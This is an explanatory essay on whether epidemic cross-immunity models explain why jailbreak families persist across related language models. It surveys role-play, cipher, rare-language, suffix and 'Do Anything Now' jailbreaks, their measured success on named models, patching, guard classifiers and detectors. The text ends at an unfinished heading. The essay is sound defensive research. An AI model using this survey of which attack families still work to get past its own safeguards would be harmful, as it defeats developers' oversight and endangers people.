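# Does cross-immunity between similar attack variants explain why jailbreak families persist across related language models?

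## Strains, immunity and jailbreaks: the background

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks come in families, which are sets of variants (particular prompts or templates) that exploit the same weakness. Role-play jailbreaks exploit a model's tendency to stay in a character that the user assigns. Encoding and cipher jailbreaks disguise a request in text that a capable model can still read but that differs from the plain requests that dominate safety training. Jailbreaks in rarely written languages exploit the shortage of refusal examples in those languages. Adversarial suffixes exploit a model's sensitivity to odd strings that an optimization program finds.

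Individual jailbreaks tend to fade, but jailbreak families last longer. *JailMeter* (2026), an evaluation framework, re-ran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT series and found lower success on newer models, most clearly within one series. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws 28 jailbreaks from the AI company Anthropic's bug bounty program, expert testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and published papers. Nineteen rely on ciphers, and the other nine use techniques such as role-play, adversarial suffixes and prompt injection. The jailbreaks were chosen for broad coverage, so their proportions don't reliably show how common each family is in real use. Still, most of the 28 came from experienced people attacking deployed safeguards, and the jailbreaks they found belong to families already familiar from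 the research literature.

Similar jailbreaks keep reappearing, in changed wording, on models that developers train in similar ways. Infectious disease offers a possible explanation. People catch influenza repeatedly because immunity to an old strain protects only partly against a new one. Epidemiologists call this partial protection cross-immunity. A patch (a fix that blocks a jailbreak by retraining the model or updating a filter) might similarly stop the variant it targets and close copies of it, while more distant variants survive and keep the family going. The question here is whether this explains why jailbreak families persist, or whether something simpler does.

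### The basic epidemic model

The standard model of an epidemic sorts hosts into three groups: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), each a fraction of the population, with recovered hosts immune. It descends from work that William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published in 1927. Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental bound on epidemic overshoot in the SIR model*, write it as three equations for how fast each fraction changes:

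dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − γI

dR/dt = γI

The transmission rate β sets how quickly infected hosts pass the disease on. New infections appear at the rate βSI because an infected host can infect only the susceptible fraction of the hosts it meets. Infected hosts recover at the rate γ, so an average infection lasts 1/γ. Eshtewy, Forootani and Ahangari Sisi (2026) list the equations' assumptions in *Survey on mathematical modeling of infectious disease dynamics*. The population is large and closed, with no births, deaths or migration. Hosts become infectious as soon as they are infected, and immunity lasts for life. Hosts also mix at random, so doubling either the susceptible or the infected group doubles the rate of new infections.

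The ratio of the two rates is the basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, which is the average number of new infections that one infection causes when no host is immune. R0 depends on the population as well as the pathogen. King, Saad-Roy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Microbial Primer* that it ranges from 12 to 18 for measles across populations.

The second equation, written as dI/dt = I(βS − γ), shows that infections rise only while βS is larger than γ, or equivalently while S is above 1/R0. Growth therefore stops once a fraction 1 − 1/R0 of the hosts is no longer susceptible. Epidemiologists call this fraction the herd immunity threshold. If R0 is 2, for example, each infection causes two more at the start. Once half the hosts are immune or currently infected, half of the would-be transmissions reach a host who cannot catch the disease, so each infection causes one more on average and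 the epidemic stops growing.

After the epidemic peaks, infected hosts go on infecting others while the number of infections falls. The final-size formula that Nguyen and colleagues derive, S∞ = exp(R0(S∞ − 1)), gives the fraction of hosts, S∞, that are never infected. For R0 = 2, that fraction is about a fifth. Under the model's assumptions, the disease then dies out, however contagious it is, because no new susceptible hosts replace those it has infected.

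Diseases that do persist break one of the assumptions. Some leave no lasting immunity. Eshtewy and colleagues give the examples of gonorrhea and computer viruses, since a cleaned machine without continuous protection can catch the same virus again. With R0 = 2 and no immunity, the infection settles at a level where half the hosts have it at any time. Other pathogens persist despite immunity, by changing or by moving elsewhere.

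### Strains and linked populations

A strain is a version of a pathogen that the immune system can tell apart from other versions. *Capturing the dynamics of pathogens with many strains* (Kucharski, Andreasen and Gog, 2015) explains that antibodies against a past influenza strain become steadily less effective as the virus evolves. The three equations above leave this out because they describe one pathogen and one kind of immunity. Models with many strains have to record which strains each host has been infected with and how much each past infection protects against other strains.

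Kucharski and colleagues distinguish two ways cross-immunity can work. A host immune to strain 1 may be less likely to catch strain 2, or may catch it but be less likely to pass it on. A patch is closer to the first, because it makes a model less likely to comply with a jailbreak.

Cross-immunity also differs from ecological interference, another form of competition between strains. *On State-Space Reduction in Multi-Strain Pathogen Models* describes this interference, in which a sick host is unavailable to catch other infections because it is ill, at home or dead. Interference happens even between unrelated diseases and ends with the illness, whereas cross-immunity is specific to strains of one pathogen, outlasts the infection, and is highest between similar strains.

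The link between similarity and protection has exceptions. Williams, St-Onge and Hébert-Dufresne (2021), in *Localization, epidemic transitions, and unpredictability of multistrain epidemics*, model protection that shrinks as the genetic distance between strains grows, which evidence from influenza supports. But they note that with dengue, a past infection may raise the risk of severe illness from a later one. The equivalent for jailbreaks would be a patch that made another variant more effective, a possibility that shouldn't be ruled out without measurement.

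Immunity gives an advantage to variants that escape it. King and colleagues write that during the COVID-19 pandemic, variants that spread more easily or partly escaped existing immunity quickly displaced earlier ones. The jailbreak hypothesis relies on the same mechanism. The more thoroughly developers patch one wording, the more an attacker gains from a wording that the patch does not cover.

Pathogens also persist by moving around a metapopulation, which is a set of local populations with some traffic between them. An infection can die out in one town and return later from another where the epidemic ran on a different schedule. In *Persistence in Epidemic Metapopulations*, Metcalf, Hampson and colleagues (2013) measured the effect by comparing 40 island countries with 138 others, reasoning that islands have weaker links to the rest of the world. After adjusting for factors such as the number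 of unvaccinated children and the level of development, they found that measles, rubella and whooping cough were roughly 1.5 to 2.25 times as likely to die out on an island. The estimate for mumps was about ten times, but few countries report mumps reliably, so that figure may be an artifact.

Aleta, Hisi and colleagues (2017), in *Human mobility networks and persistence of rapidly mutating pathogens*, simulated an influenza-like infection among 100 million hosts, who mixed at random inside local populations and sometimes traveled between them. The infection survived best at intermediate levels of travel. It often died out where it started when there was very little travel, and the whole system behaved as one big population when there was a great deal. Other models of linked populations have found that persistence keeps rising with travel, so the result depends on details such as how hosts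 become susceptible again.

### How models learn to refuse, and what they share

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous body of text. Each pretraining run produces one base model, which can continue a text but has not yet learned to follow instructions or refuse them. Developers then train it further to act as an assistant. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe the usual stages as supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example responses, and preference optimization, where it learns to favor better responses over worse ones. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, can take place in either stage or both.

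A developer can also patch jailbreaks without changing the model, by adding or updating a guard classifier, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs. Updating the guard is quicker than retraining the main model. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines a related idea, that small models which break on the same jailbreaks as a large one could help protect it.

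Researchers score a jailbreak by its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge (often another language model) counts as successful. Angell and colleagues warn that results can vary wildly with the choice of judge and the number of responses sampled. A judge that only looks for stock phrases of refusal will count a useless answer as a success. *JailMeter*, which counts only answers that deliver what the request asked for, found that some smaller models had lower success rates than larger ones because they could not follow a complicated jailbreak. A low success rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a model is immune or has been patched.

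Models form a training lineage when they share a base model, safety data or a teacher. Sharing a base model is the most literal kind of descent, and it happens when two developers download the same model and each trains it further. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) reproduced this on purpose in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took 75 base models, three from each of 25 mixtures of pretraining data, and gave each one the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. The resulting pairs, which they call monozygotic twins, broke on nearly the same jailbreaks, while models from separate pretraining runs on identical data differed noticeably in which jailbreaks worked on them.

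Shared safety data is a looser tie between models, but probably a very common one, because much of the data is public. All 150 models in that experiment learned to refuse from Tülu 3, an open training recipe whose safety data includes WildGuardMix, WildJailbreak and CoCoNot. The open model OLMo 2 1B was also trained with this recipe. Some of the recipe's safety examples are jailbreaks collected from the wild, and Chang and colleagues had to drop test prompts that also appeared in the training data. A shared dataset works rather like a common vaccine, in that every model trained on it is trained against the same past variants and may be left with the same gaps.

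Distillation links two models by training one, the student, to imitate the responses of the other, the teacher. The two may come from different companies and have different base models. Angell and colleagues used only the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, yet jailbreaks made for the student then worked better on the teacher.

### Cross-immunity and transfer

Cross-immunity and transfer are easy to confuse because both concern whether something learned in one case carries over to a similar one. Cross-immunity is a relation between variants, in which a patch against variant B also stops variant A on the same model. Transfer is a relation between models. Variant A transfers if it works on one model and also works on a second. In research on transfer, the first model is the source and the second the target.

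The grid below uses invented success rates. Model 1 appears twice, before and after its developer patches it against variant B, with no other changes.

| | Model 1, before the patch | Model 1, after a patch against B | Model 2, no patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 60% | 20% | 45% |
| Variant B | 70% | 5% | 50% |

The drop from 60% to 20% in the top row shows cross-immunity, because A's success rate fell by two-thirds even though the developer never trained the model against A. Comparing 60% with 45% in the same row shows transfer, because only the model changes and no patch is involved. The drop from 70% to 5% in the bottom row is the direct effect of the patch on its own target.

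Cross-immunity and transfer don't always occur together. If A had stayed at 60% after the patch, there would be no cross-immunity, but A could still transfer to model 2. They also help a family persist in different ways. Weak cross-immunity lets a reworded variant keep working on a model that its developer has just patched, while strong transfer lets an old variant work, word for word, on a model that nobody has patched yet. Transfer doesn't depend on similarity between variants, so it could sustain a family for years on its own.

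A defense built for model 1 might also protect model 2. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, observe that earlier work had shown attacks transferring between models, but that nobody had systematically studied whether defenses do. To include defense transfer, the grid would need a fourth column for model 2 after it receives the same patch.

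Real model releases seldom change only one component. A new version of a commercial model may have a new base model, new safety data and a new guard classifier. When an old jailbreak fails on the new version, as many did in the *JailMeter* tests, the developer may have patched it directly, a patch against a similar jailbreak may have covered it, or it may have failed to transfer to a different base model. Separating these explanations takes an experiment that changes one component at a time.

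## Deciding what counts as a strain, a host and persistence

Any such experiment has to define its strains and hosts first. With influenza, the host is a person and a laboratory can usually identify the strain. With jailbreaks, researchers have to choose what counts as each, and the choice can decide the result in advance. For example, strains die out quickly if every exact prompt counts as a separate strain, but if all role-play counts as one strain, that strain has lasted for years.

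### What plays the part of a strain

The narrowest definition of a strain is the exact prompt. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) splits a prompt into an exploit, the text that gets past the model's safety training, and a payload, the harmful request. An exact prompt contains both. Anyone can search for it online and re-run it word for word, so its survival is easy to measure. But under this definition, swapping the payload or correcting a typo creates a new strain. And when the prompt stops working, it's unclear whether the developer patched the exploit or trained the model harder against that request.

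Treating the template (the exploit alone) as the strain avoids the second problem, because a tester can hold the payloads fixed. But someone still has to decide what counts as a template. Piet and colleagues reviewed 2,674 distinct prompts that an earlier project had labeled as jailbreaks and found that only about a third were reusable templates. The rest included stories written for a single purpose, harmful requests with no jailbreak attached, and notes on how to use a prompt.

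It is also easy to generate new templates. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial safeguards by the research group FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million distinct variants even with limits on how they combine. Nobody can track that many strains individually, so a usable model has to group them into families.

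Researchers group variants by wording or by weakness. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. They grouped the prompts by edit distance, which counts the single-character changes that turn one text into another, and found 131 clusters. A program can repeat this procedure exactly, but it separates prompts that exploit the same weakness in different words. For example, the prompts in several of the largest clusters all assign the model a character.

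In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng instead sort 43 jailbreak methods by the weakness they exploit. The four groups cover gaps in the training data, patterns of human behavior that the model has learned, its limited attention over a long prompt, and its tendency to continue an answer the way it began. Grouping by weakness suits the cross-immunity hypothesis better, because the hypothesis is about families that persist while their wordings change. However, it requires someone to judge why each jailbreak works.

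Many jailbreaks also exploit several weaknesses at once. Zhou and colleagues give these several labels. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), an industry test of known jailbreak techniques, instead assigns each jailbreak to one category by its main mechanism. Using only one label can create a false appearance of cross-immunity. Suppose a patch against encoding jailbreaks also stops one that combines encoding with role-play. If a researcher has labeled that jailbreak only as role-play, the patch seems to protect against a different family, when it actually blocked the encoding they share.

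A family's average success rate can also hide large differences between its methods. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) re-ran 30 published jailbreak methods on ten models. Methods that disguise the request succeeded an average of 26% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.1, but one of them never worked and another worked 94% of the time.

### What plays the part of a host

A host could be a checkpoint, which is one saved copy of a model's weights. Checkpoints make experiments repeatable and suit questions about what models inherit from a shared base model. But a checkpoint never changes, so it never gains immunity. A jailbreak that works on a downloaded model will always work on that copy, and as Maple and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally patch open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). A variant's persistence on a checkpoint is therefore guaranteed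 and uninformative.

The host could instead be a deployed system: the model plus its guard classifiers and other filters. This is what attackers face, and it can gain immunity, which can happen quickly if the developer only has to update a filter. But an outside tester usually sees only the final answer and can't tell whether the model refused or a filter was triggered. The company may also change either one without announcing it.

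A third candidate is the user who passes prompts on. Transmission is literal in this case, since one person posts a jailbreak and others copy it. A researcher could in principle estimate a reproduction number from the reposts. Shen and colleagues traced jailbreak prompts to 803 accounts. About 79% shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 accounts kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. Prompts typically appeared first on Reddit or the chat platform Discord, and reached prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later.

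But sharing a prompt doesn't show that it works, and some sharing happens out of public view. One cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users asked each other not to post the prompts publicly so they could avoid detection. A count of public posts would miss most of that period.

The most useful way to study cross-immunity is to treat each template as a strain and each deployed system as a host, and to group templates into families before testing, according to the weakness they exploit. Patches act on deployed systems, and the hypothesis is about how a patch against one template affects another. Users then have roughly the role that mosquitoes have in malaria, carrying templates from one system to another.

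### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

In the basic epidemic model, each infection removes a host from the susceptible group. A successful jailbreak leaves the model in that group, because each new conversation starts from the same weights. The model is as vulnerable to that jailbreak, and to every other, as it was before. The infection term −βSI therefore drops out of the equation for S, the number of susceptible hosts, and only patching reduces S.

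Jailbreak variants don't compete for hosts as pathogens do, and ten of them can work on the same model at full strength. When one influenza strain declines as another rises, the cause might be cross-immunity or ecological interference. Jailbreaks can't interfere with each other inside a model, which removes that source of confusion. They do compete for people's attention, because a user with one working prompt has little reason to look for another.

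Another difference is that a person's immune system responds to an infection automatically, while a jailbroken model stays the same until its developer notices the jailbreak, decides to act and releases a patch. Patching is more like vaccination than recovery, and it can happen before any attacker has used the jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker describes finding jailbreaks, reporting them to OpenAI and Anthropic, and working with the companies on fixes.

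The recovery term in the basic model, γI, makes immunity grow in proportion to current infections. The equivalent rate for jailbreaks depends on developers' attention, which a widely shared prompt is more likely to get than an obscure one. A patch to a hosted model also reaches all its users at once, unlike a vaccination campaign, which reaches people one at a time.

The host population is also small. A few dozen widely used systems are too few to model as continuous fractions of a large population, and attackers choose their targets instead of meeting them at random. New systems also keep arriving, and one with weak safety training is a new susceptible host for old variants, like a birth in a disease model.

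### What the 2023 data show

Shen and colleagues report that five jailbreak prompts reached a 95% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and that the earliest of them had "persisted online for over 240 days". That figure measures how long the prompt was online, not how long it went unpatched. The success rates come from versions of the two models that OpenAI froze in March 2023, so they can't show when the company patched the live product.

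In a second test, which is a better guide to patching, Shen and colleagues ran the same prompts on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The table gives the share of forbidden questions each version answered.

| GPT-3.5 version | No jailbreak | Prompts from the 11 largest clusters, average | Best prompt from those clusters | Prompts from smaller clusters, average | Best prompt from smaller clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
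| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Most of the prompts stopped working between June and November. The November version answered about 42% of the questions when users asked them plainly (the set included milder topics such as legal and financial advice), but only 10% when users added a well-known jailbreak. It also refused to add one and one when the request was inside an old jailbreak prompt. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard, and it seems to have reacted to the wording of the jailbreaks rather than the harm in the request.

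Immunity of that kind should be narrow, and it was, since altering a tenth of the words raised the best success rate on the November version from 48% to 86%. Prompts from the less popular clusters also held up somewhat better than the famous ones, as one would expect if developers patch what they notice. So individual variants had mostly stopped working on this system, while their close relatives still worked.

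In the same data, clusters with fewer than nine prompts circulated for 42 days on average, and larger ones for 208 days. Part of that gap arises because clusters with more prompts tend to have more time between their first and last. The cluster around the original "Do Anything Now" role-play prompt ran from January to October 2023 and then stopped, possibly because of patching. Two other large clusters were still gaining prompts in mid-December, shortly before the data end, so their full lifetimes are unknown.

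Piet and colleagues measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changed over time. Their dataset has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign queries from February to December 2023. They trained the detector on the first month of data and did not update it. Over the following nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

A second detector retrained itself every week, using its own predictions as labels. With both detectors set to flag one benign query in a thousand, the self-trained one caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the fixed one 95.8%. Weekly retraining with human labels did no better than self-training. Self-training worked because new jailbreaks mostly resembled old ones, so protection carried over well between human-written templates. It hardly carried over to machine-generated ones. The self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful jailbreaks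 from two automated methods that were absent from the dataset.

The timeline is weaker evidence because much of it is simulated. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from 76 templates on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted prompts up or down. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten jailbreaks at random. On average, half of the draws favored templates with the most votes and half favored those gaining votes fastest. They treated each template as first appearing on the day its votes peaked.

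Votes partly reflect whether a prompt worked for the people voting, but a template can keep its votes long after a patch. The series therefore tracks popularity and can't be used to measure how long any jailbreak kept working. The limit of ten draws a day also forces the templates to compete, because one can gain draws only if others lose them. A multi-strain model fitted to this series would show competition between strains whether or not any patch had caused it.

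### Old jailbreaks on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 provide more evidence about success. Fang and colleagues tested 30 methods dating from 2023 to 2025. Each worked at least half the time on GPT-3.5-Turbo, with an average success rate of 78.8%. On GPT-5.1 the average was 29.5%, and six methods never worked. Two of those six date from 2023, one built on nested fiction and the other on an automated search for effective rewordings. But a method from October 2024 that packages the request in a structured format still succeeded 78% of the time, about a year after publication.

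Many of these methods write a fresh prompt for each target, and some adjust it in response to the target's replies, so re-running a method tests something closer to a family than to a single variant. When a method fails completely, as the automated search did on GPT-5.1, the developer has blocked a range of wordings.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) has a similar result for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Four existing methods all scored zero. A newer method, which its inventors had already disclosed, was much less effective than on earlier models but still succeeded in 38% of attempts.

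However, the decline isn't steady. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested two older jailbreak families, one using persuasion and the other an automated search, on three of Anthropic's Claude models. The attacks succeeded in 2.7% of attempts on Fable 5, 5.8% on Opus 4.8 and 8.2% on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. These rates are all low, but they show that a new release can lose some of the protection its predecessor had.

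Differences between companies are much larger. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) re-ran a published method that spreads a request over several conversation turns, and it succeeded 96% to 100% of the time on six of ten leading models. Timm and colleagues tested the flagship models of July 2026 with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 assembled by experts. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five dangerous fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Of the expert jailbreaks, 385 were universal for Grok 4.5, 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

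Timm and colleagues mostly adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them, reasoning that companies patch widely circulated prompts but the underlying mechanism carries over. The cross-immunity hypothesis would predict this, but they assumed it and did not establish it in their test. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that xAI and Google never defended thoroughly against these families, so the families could persist on Grok and Gemini without escaping any immunity. One comparison hints at selective patching. Grok 4.5 had none of the ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons that experts had found on Grok 4.3, but it had about as many or more in the other four fields.

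Open-weight models show the same unevenness. Maple and colleagues ran 11 known jailbreaks on eight of them, which raised the share of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%. Role-play and template jailbreaks were among the most effective, years after they first appeared. But three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses with the jailbreaks than without them, possibly because they detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse whatever it contains, as GPT-3.5 did in November 2023.

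The research program Failure First ran the most direct but smallest test of very old prompts, trying five "Do Anything Now" prompts from 2022 and 2023 on two small models. None worked on Llama 3.2, and three worked on a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Zero successes in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate as high as 45%, so this test adds little to the larger ones.

### A definition of persistence that can be tested

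Results like these are hard to combine because studies measure success differently. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found that jailbreaks in rarely written languages scored 96.0% when a program searched the answers for keywords and 2.7% when a language model judged them by stricter rules. A jailbreak family can therefore seem to disappear or return just because the judge changed between two tests. *JailMeter* compared existing judging methods on 330 hand-labeled responses. One method caught nearly all the successes, but most of the responses it flagged were not successes. Another missed about three-quarters of the successes.

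Chance also affects the result of a jailbreak attempt. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) reports scores for ten answers to each of many jailbreak prompts. For nearly one prompt in five, the scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest. We can learn very little about such a prompt from a single attempt.

A usable definition therefore has to fix the requests, the judge and the number of attempts. It also needs a comparison with plain requests, since the November version of GPT-3.5 answered many of those without a jailbreak. Let a(v, m) be the attack success rate of variant v on deployed system m, and let a₀(m) be the success rate of the same requests with no jailbreak. A variant works on a system if a(v, m) exceeds a₀(m) by more than chance would explain and reaches a threshold θ set beforehand by the tester.

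A family persists from an earlier release of a system, m₁, to a later one, m₂, if both of these hold:

1. At least one variant in the family works on m₁.
2. At least one of N variants works on m₂, where the tester fixes N, the family's boundaries and the way of drawing variants before seeing any results from m₂.

The right threshold depends on what the attacker needs. Timm and colleagues use 75%, which suits someone who needs reliable answers to many questions. Someone with a single question can keep trying, and a jailbreak that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

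Fixing N is just as important. With more than 100 million possible variants, a long enough search might find one that still works in almost any family, so two tests are comparable only if they use the same N. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn variants works, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the family's variants work, but can't conclude that the family is extinct.

A family can meet this definition in two ways. The variant that worked on m₁ may still work on m₂, which leaves nothing for cross-immunity to explain. Or the developer may have patched that variant, and a different one works on m₂. Only the second case is informative about cross-immunity. Shen and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5 comes closest to it, because known prompts failed on the November version but reworded copies succeeded. However, the copies were near-duplicates of known prompts rather than a fresh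 sample from a whole family, and the test covers only eight months of a single product.

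## What cross-immunity predicts in a single population

Cross-immunity is only one possible reason a patched jailbreak comes back in new wording. To distinguish it from the others, researchers need to know its other effects, such as whether it would limit which variants could work at the same time and whether it would let old ones return. Epidemiologists have worked out these effects for diseases in a single population whose hosts mix at random.

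The main difficulty is keeping track of immunity. With two strains, a host may have had neither, one or both, and may be currently infected, which makes eight groups. For n strains, Kucharski and colleagues count (n + 2) × 2^(n−1) groups, or 6,144 for ten strains. Much of the work on multi-strain models has gone into reducing the number of groups.

### Four strains and three outcomes

Gupta, Ferguson and Anderson published one such shortcut in 1998. They describe a strain by a few sites (loci) that the immune system recognizes, each of which comes in several versions (alleles). If there are two sites, with allele a or b at the first and x or y at the second, there are four possible strains: ax, ay, bx and by. Strain ax shares an allele with ay and with bx, but none with by. Strains that share no alleles are called discordant, so there are two discordant pairs, ax with by and ay with bx.

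Lourenço, Wikramaratna and Gupta (2015), in *MANTIS*, a software package for running the model, describe the population with three overlapping fractions for each strain i. The fraction yᵢ is infectious with strain i now. The fraction zᵢ has caught strain i at some point, and wᵢ has caught either strain i or a relative that shares an allele with it. They change as follows:

dzᵢ/dt = βyᵢ(1 − zᵢ) − μzᵢ

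dwᵢ/dt = βYᵢ(1 − wᵢ) − μwᵢ

dyᵢ/dt = βyᵢ[(1 − wᵢ) + (1 − c)(wᵢ − zᵢ)] − (γ + μ)yᵢ

Here β and γ are the transmission and recovery rates, as before, and Yᵢ is the total fraction infectious with strain i or its relatives. Hosts die at the rate μ, and newborn hosts with no immunity replace them. The new parameter, c, is the strength of cross-immunity, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

The terms in the square bracket group hosts by the strains they have caught. The fraction 1 − wᵢ has caught neither strain i nor a relative and is fully susceptible to strain i. The fraction wᵢ − zᵢ has caught a relative but not strain i, and is weighted by 1 − c. Hosts who have caught strain i contribute zero. The strain spreads as long as R0 times the bracket is above 1.

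In *Analysis of symmetries in models of multi-strain infections*, Blyuss (2018) proves that a discordant pair can keep out the other two strains if R0 is below 1/(2(1 − c)). For example, suppose R0 is 2 and ax and by have settled at their long-run levels, where half the hosts have had ax and half have had by. Two-thirds of hosts have then had at least one of them. (The share would be three-quarters if the two infections were independent, but older hosts are more likely to have had both.) Now ay arrives, which shares an allele with each. A third of the hosts have no immunity to it, and each of the rest contributes only 1 − c times as much to its spread. Its reproduction number is therefore 2 × (1/3 + 2/3 × (1 − c)), which falls below 1 when c exceeds 0.75. If c is 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.33 and ay spreads, but if c is 0.9, it is 0.8 and ay dies out.

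In this model, cross-immunity makes hosts less likely to pass a strain on, whereas a patch is more like a reduced chance of catching it. This difference doesn't affect the threshold. *Antigenic distance and cross-immunity, invasibility and coexistence of pathogen strains* (Adams and Sasaki, 2010) uses a model in which immunity reduces the chance of infection, and the same formula applies.

Under weak cross-immunity, all the strains coexist at steady and equal levels. Under strong cross-immunity, one discordant set dominates and the other strains nearly or completely disappear. The starting conditions determine which set dominates, since the strains are otherwise identical. Under intermediate cross-immunity, strains replace one another in cycles or in no regular order, because each can temporarily suppress its relatives but can't eliminate them.

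The table gives values of c for each outcome. The four-strain results come from Blyuss and the six-strain results from Lourenço and colleagues, and both sets are from simulations at particular values of c. Minayev and Ferguson (2008), in *Improving the realism of deterministic multi-strain models*, located the boundaries between outcomes for a version with three alleles at each of five sites.

| Version of the model | All strains coexist | Cycles or chaos | One discordant set dominates |
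|---|---|---|---|
| 4 strains, R0 about 4 | 0.4 | 0.53 to 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 strains, R0 about 4 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 243 strains, R0 = 2 | below 0.36 | 0.36 to 0.71 | above 0.71 |

In the four-strain cycles, ax and by peak together, and ay and bx peak half a cycle later. Blyuss also simulated six strains and found that they followed one another in a fixed order at c = 0.54 and in a chaotic order at c = 0.75. *On the determinants of population structure in antigenically diverse pathogens*, a 2002 paper on other multi-strain models, reports similar patterns: steady and even, steady but uneven, and oscillating.

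Discordant sets also exist in nature. Lourenço and colleagues give the example of *Neisseria meningitidis*, a bacterium that causes meningitis. Its surface proteins come in many versions, but the combinations found around the world overlap much less than they could.

If cross-immunity between jailbreaks is strong, the ones that survive should have little in common. Comparing long-lived families can't test this, because researchers define families by the weaknesses they exploit, so the families would differ in this way with or without cross-immunity. A fairer test would check whether, within one family, the templates that still work after a round of patches are less alike than a random sample of the templates that worked before it.

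### How quickly protection fades

The 1998 model assumes the same protection between any two related strains, whether they share one of five alleles or four of five. Minayev and Ferguson relaxed this assumption by letting protection fall linearly with the number of sites at which strains differ. In their model, with 80% protection against the closest relatives, the discordant sets were stable only if each further difference removed less than about 3% of that protection. When each removed more than 5%, the sets broke up and the dynamics became chaotic.

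Adams and Sasaki varied the shape of the decline instead. In their model, a host that has been infected with one strain keeps a susceptibility of h^q to another, where h is the share of sites at which the two strains differ. Protection is therefore 1 − h^q, and q controls how it fades as h grows. For two strains that differ at a fifth of their sites, protection is 96% if q = 2, 80% if q = 1 and 55% if q = 1/2.

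If q is 1 or less, a third strain can always invade a population where two strains have settled. In simulations with q = 1 or q = 1/2, at least six strains could coexist, and Adams and Sasaki expect such a pathogen to form a cloud of strains with little structure. Cross-immunity spaces strains out only if q is above 1, meaning it stays high between close relatives. Newcomers too close to an established strain may then fail, which leaves gaps between the survivors.

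In the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5, changing a tenth of the words restored most of the success that the best known prompt had lost. Protection that weakens after such a small change resembles the case with q below 1, where many close variants coexist. But the result comes from one product, and the number of changed words may be a poor measure of how different two jailbreaks are.

Gog and Grenfell (2002) offered another way to cut down the bookkeeping, and theirs allows any pattern of cross-immunity. Kucharski and colleagues, who include Gog, explain that it ignores which infections a host has had and records only which strains the host is immune to now. If sᵢ is the fraction of hosts susceptible to strain i, and Iᵢ the fraction infected with it, the model needs two equations per strain:

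dsᵢ/dt = μ(1 − sᵢ) − βsᵢ Σⱼ cᵢⱼIⱼ

dIᵢ/dt = βsᵢIᵢ − (γ + μ)Iᵢ

The number cᵢⱼ is the chance that infection with strain j makes a susceptible host immune to strain i. A model of ten strains needs only 20 equations, and a researcher can fill in the table of cᵢⱼ values from measurements.

In the simplest reading of the model, immunity is all or nothing. If cᵢⱼ is two-thirds, then two-thirds of the hosts who catch strain j become completely immune to strain i and the rest gain no protection. Patches may instead give partial protection, as in the invented example in the background section, where a patch against variant B cut variant A's success from 60% to 20% on a single system. If immunity were all or nothing, the patch would block A completely on two-thirds of systems and do nothing on the others. A's average success would still be 20%, but an attacker with many attempts would do better against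 partial protection, because every system would still be breakable.

The predictions also depend on how a model tracks immunity. Kucharski and colleagues note that the cycles found in models that track infection history are absent from models like Gog and Grenfell's, and that nobody has established exactly which assumptions produce them. The presence or absence of cycles in which old jailbreaks go out of use and return would therefore be weak evidence for or against cross-immunity.

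Gog and Grenfell's model also can't easily handle a strain that wasn't included at the start, because it doesn't record the past infections needed to calculate immunity to the new strain. This is a serious limitation for jailbreaks, because attackers keep writing new variants.

### When a new variant can spread

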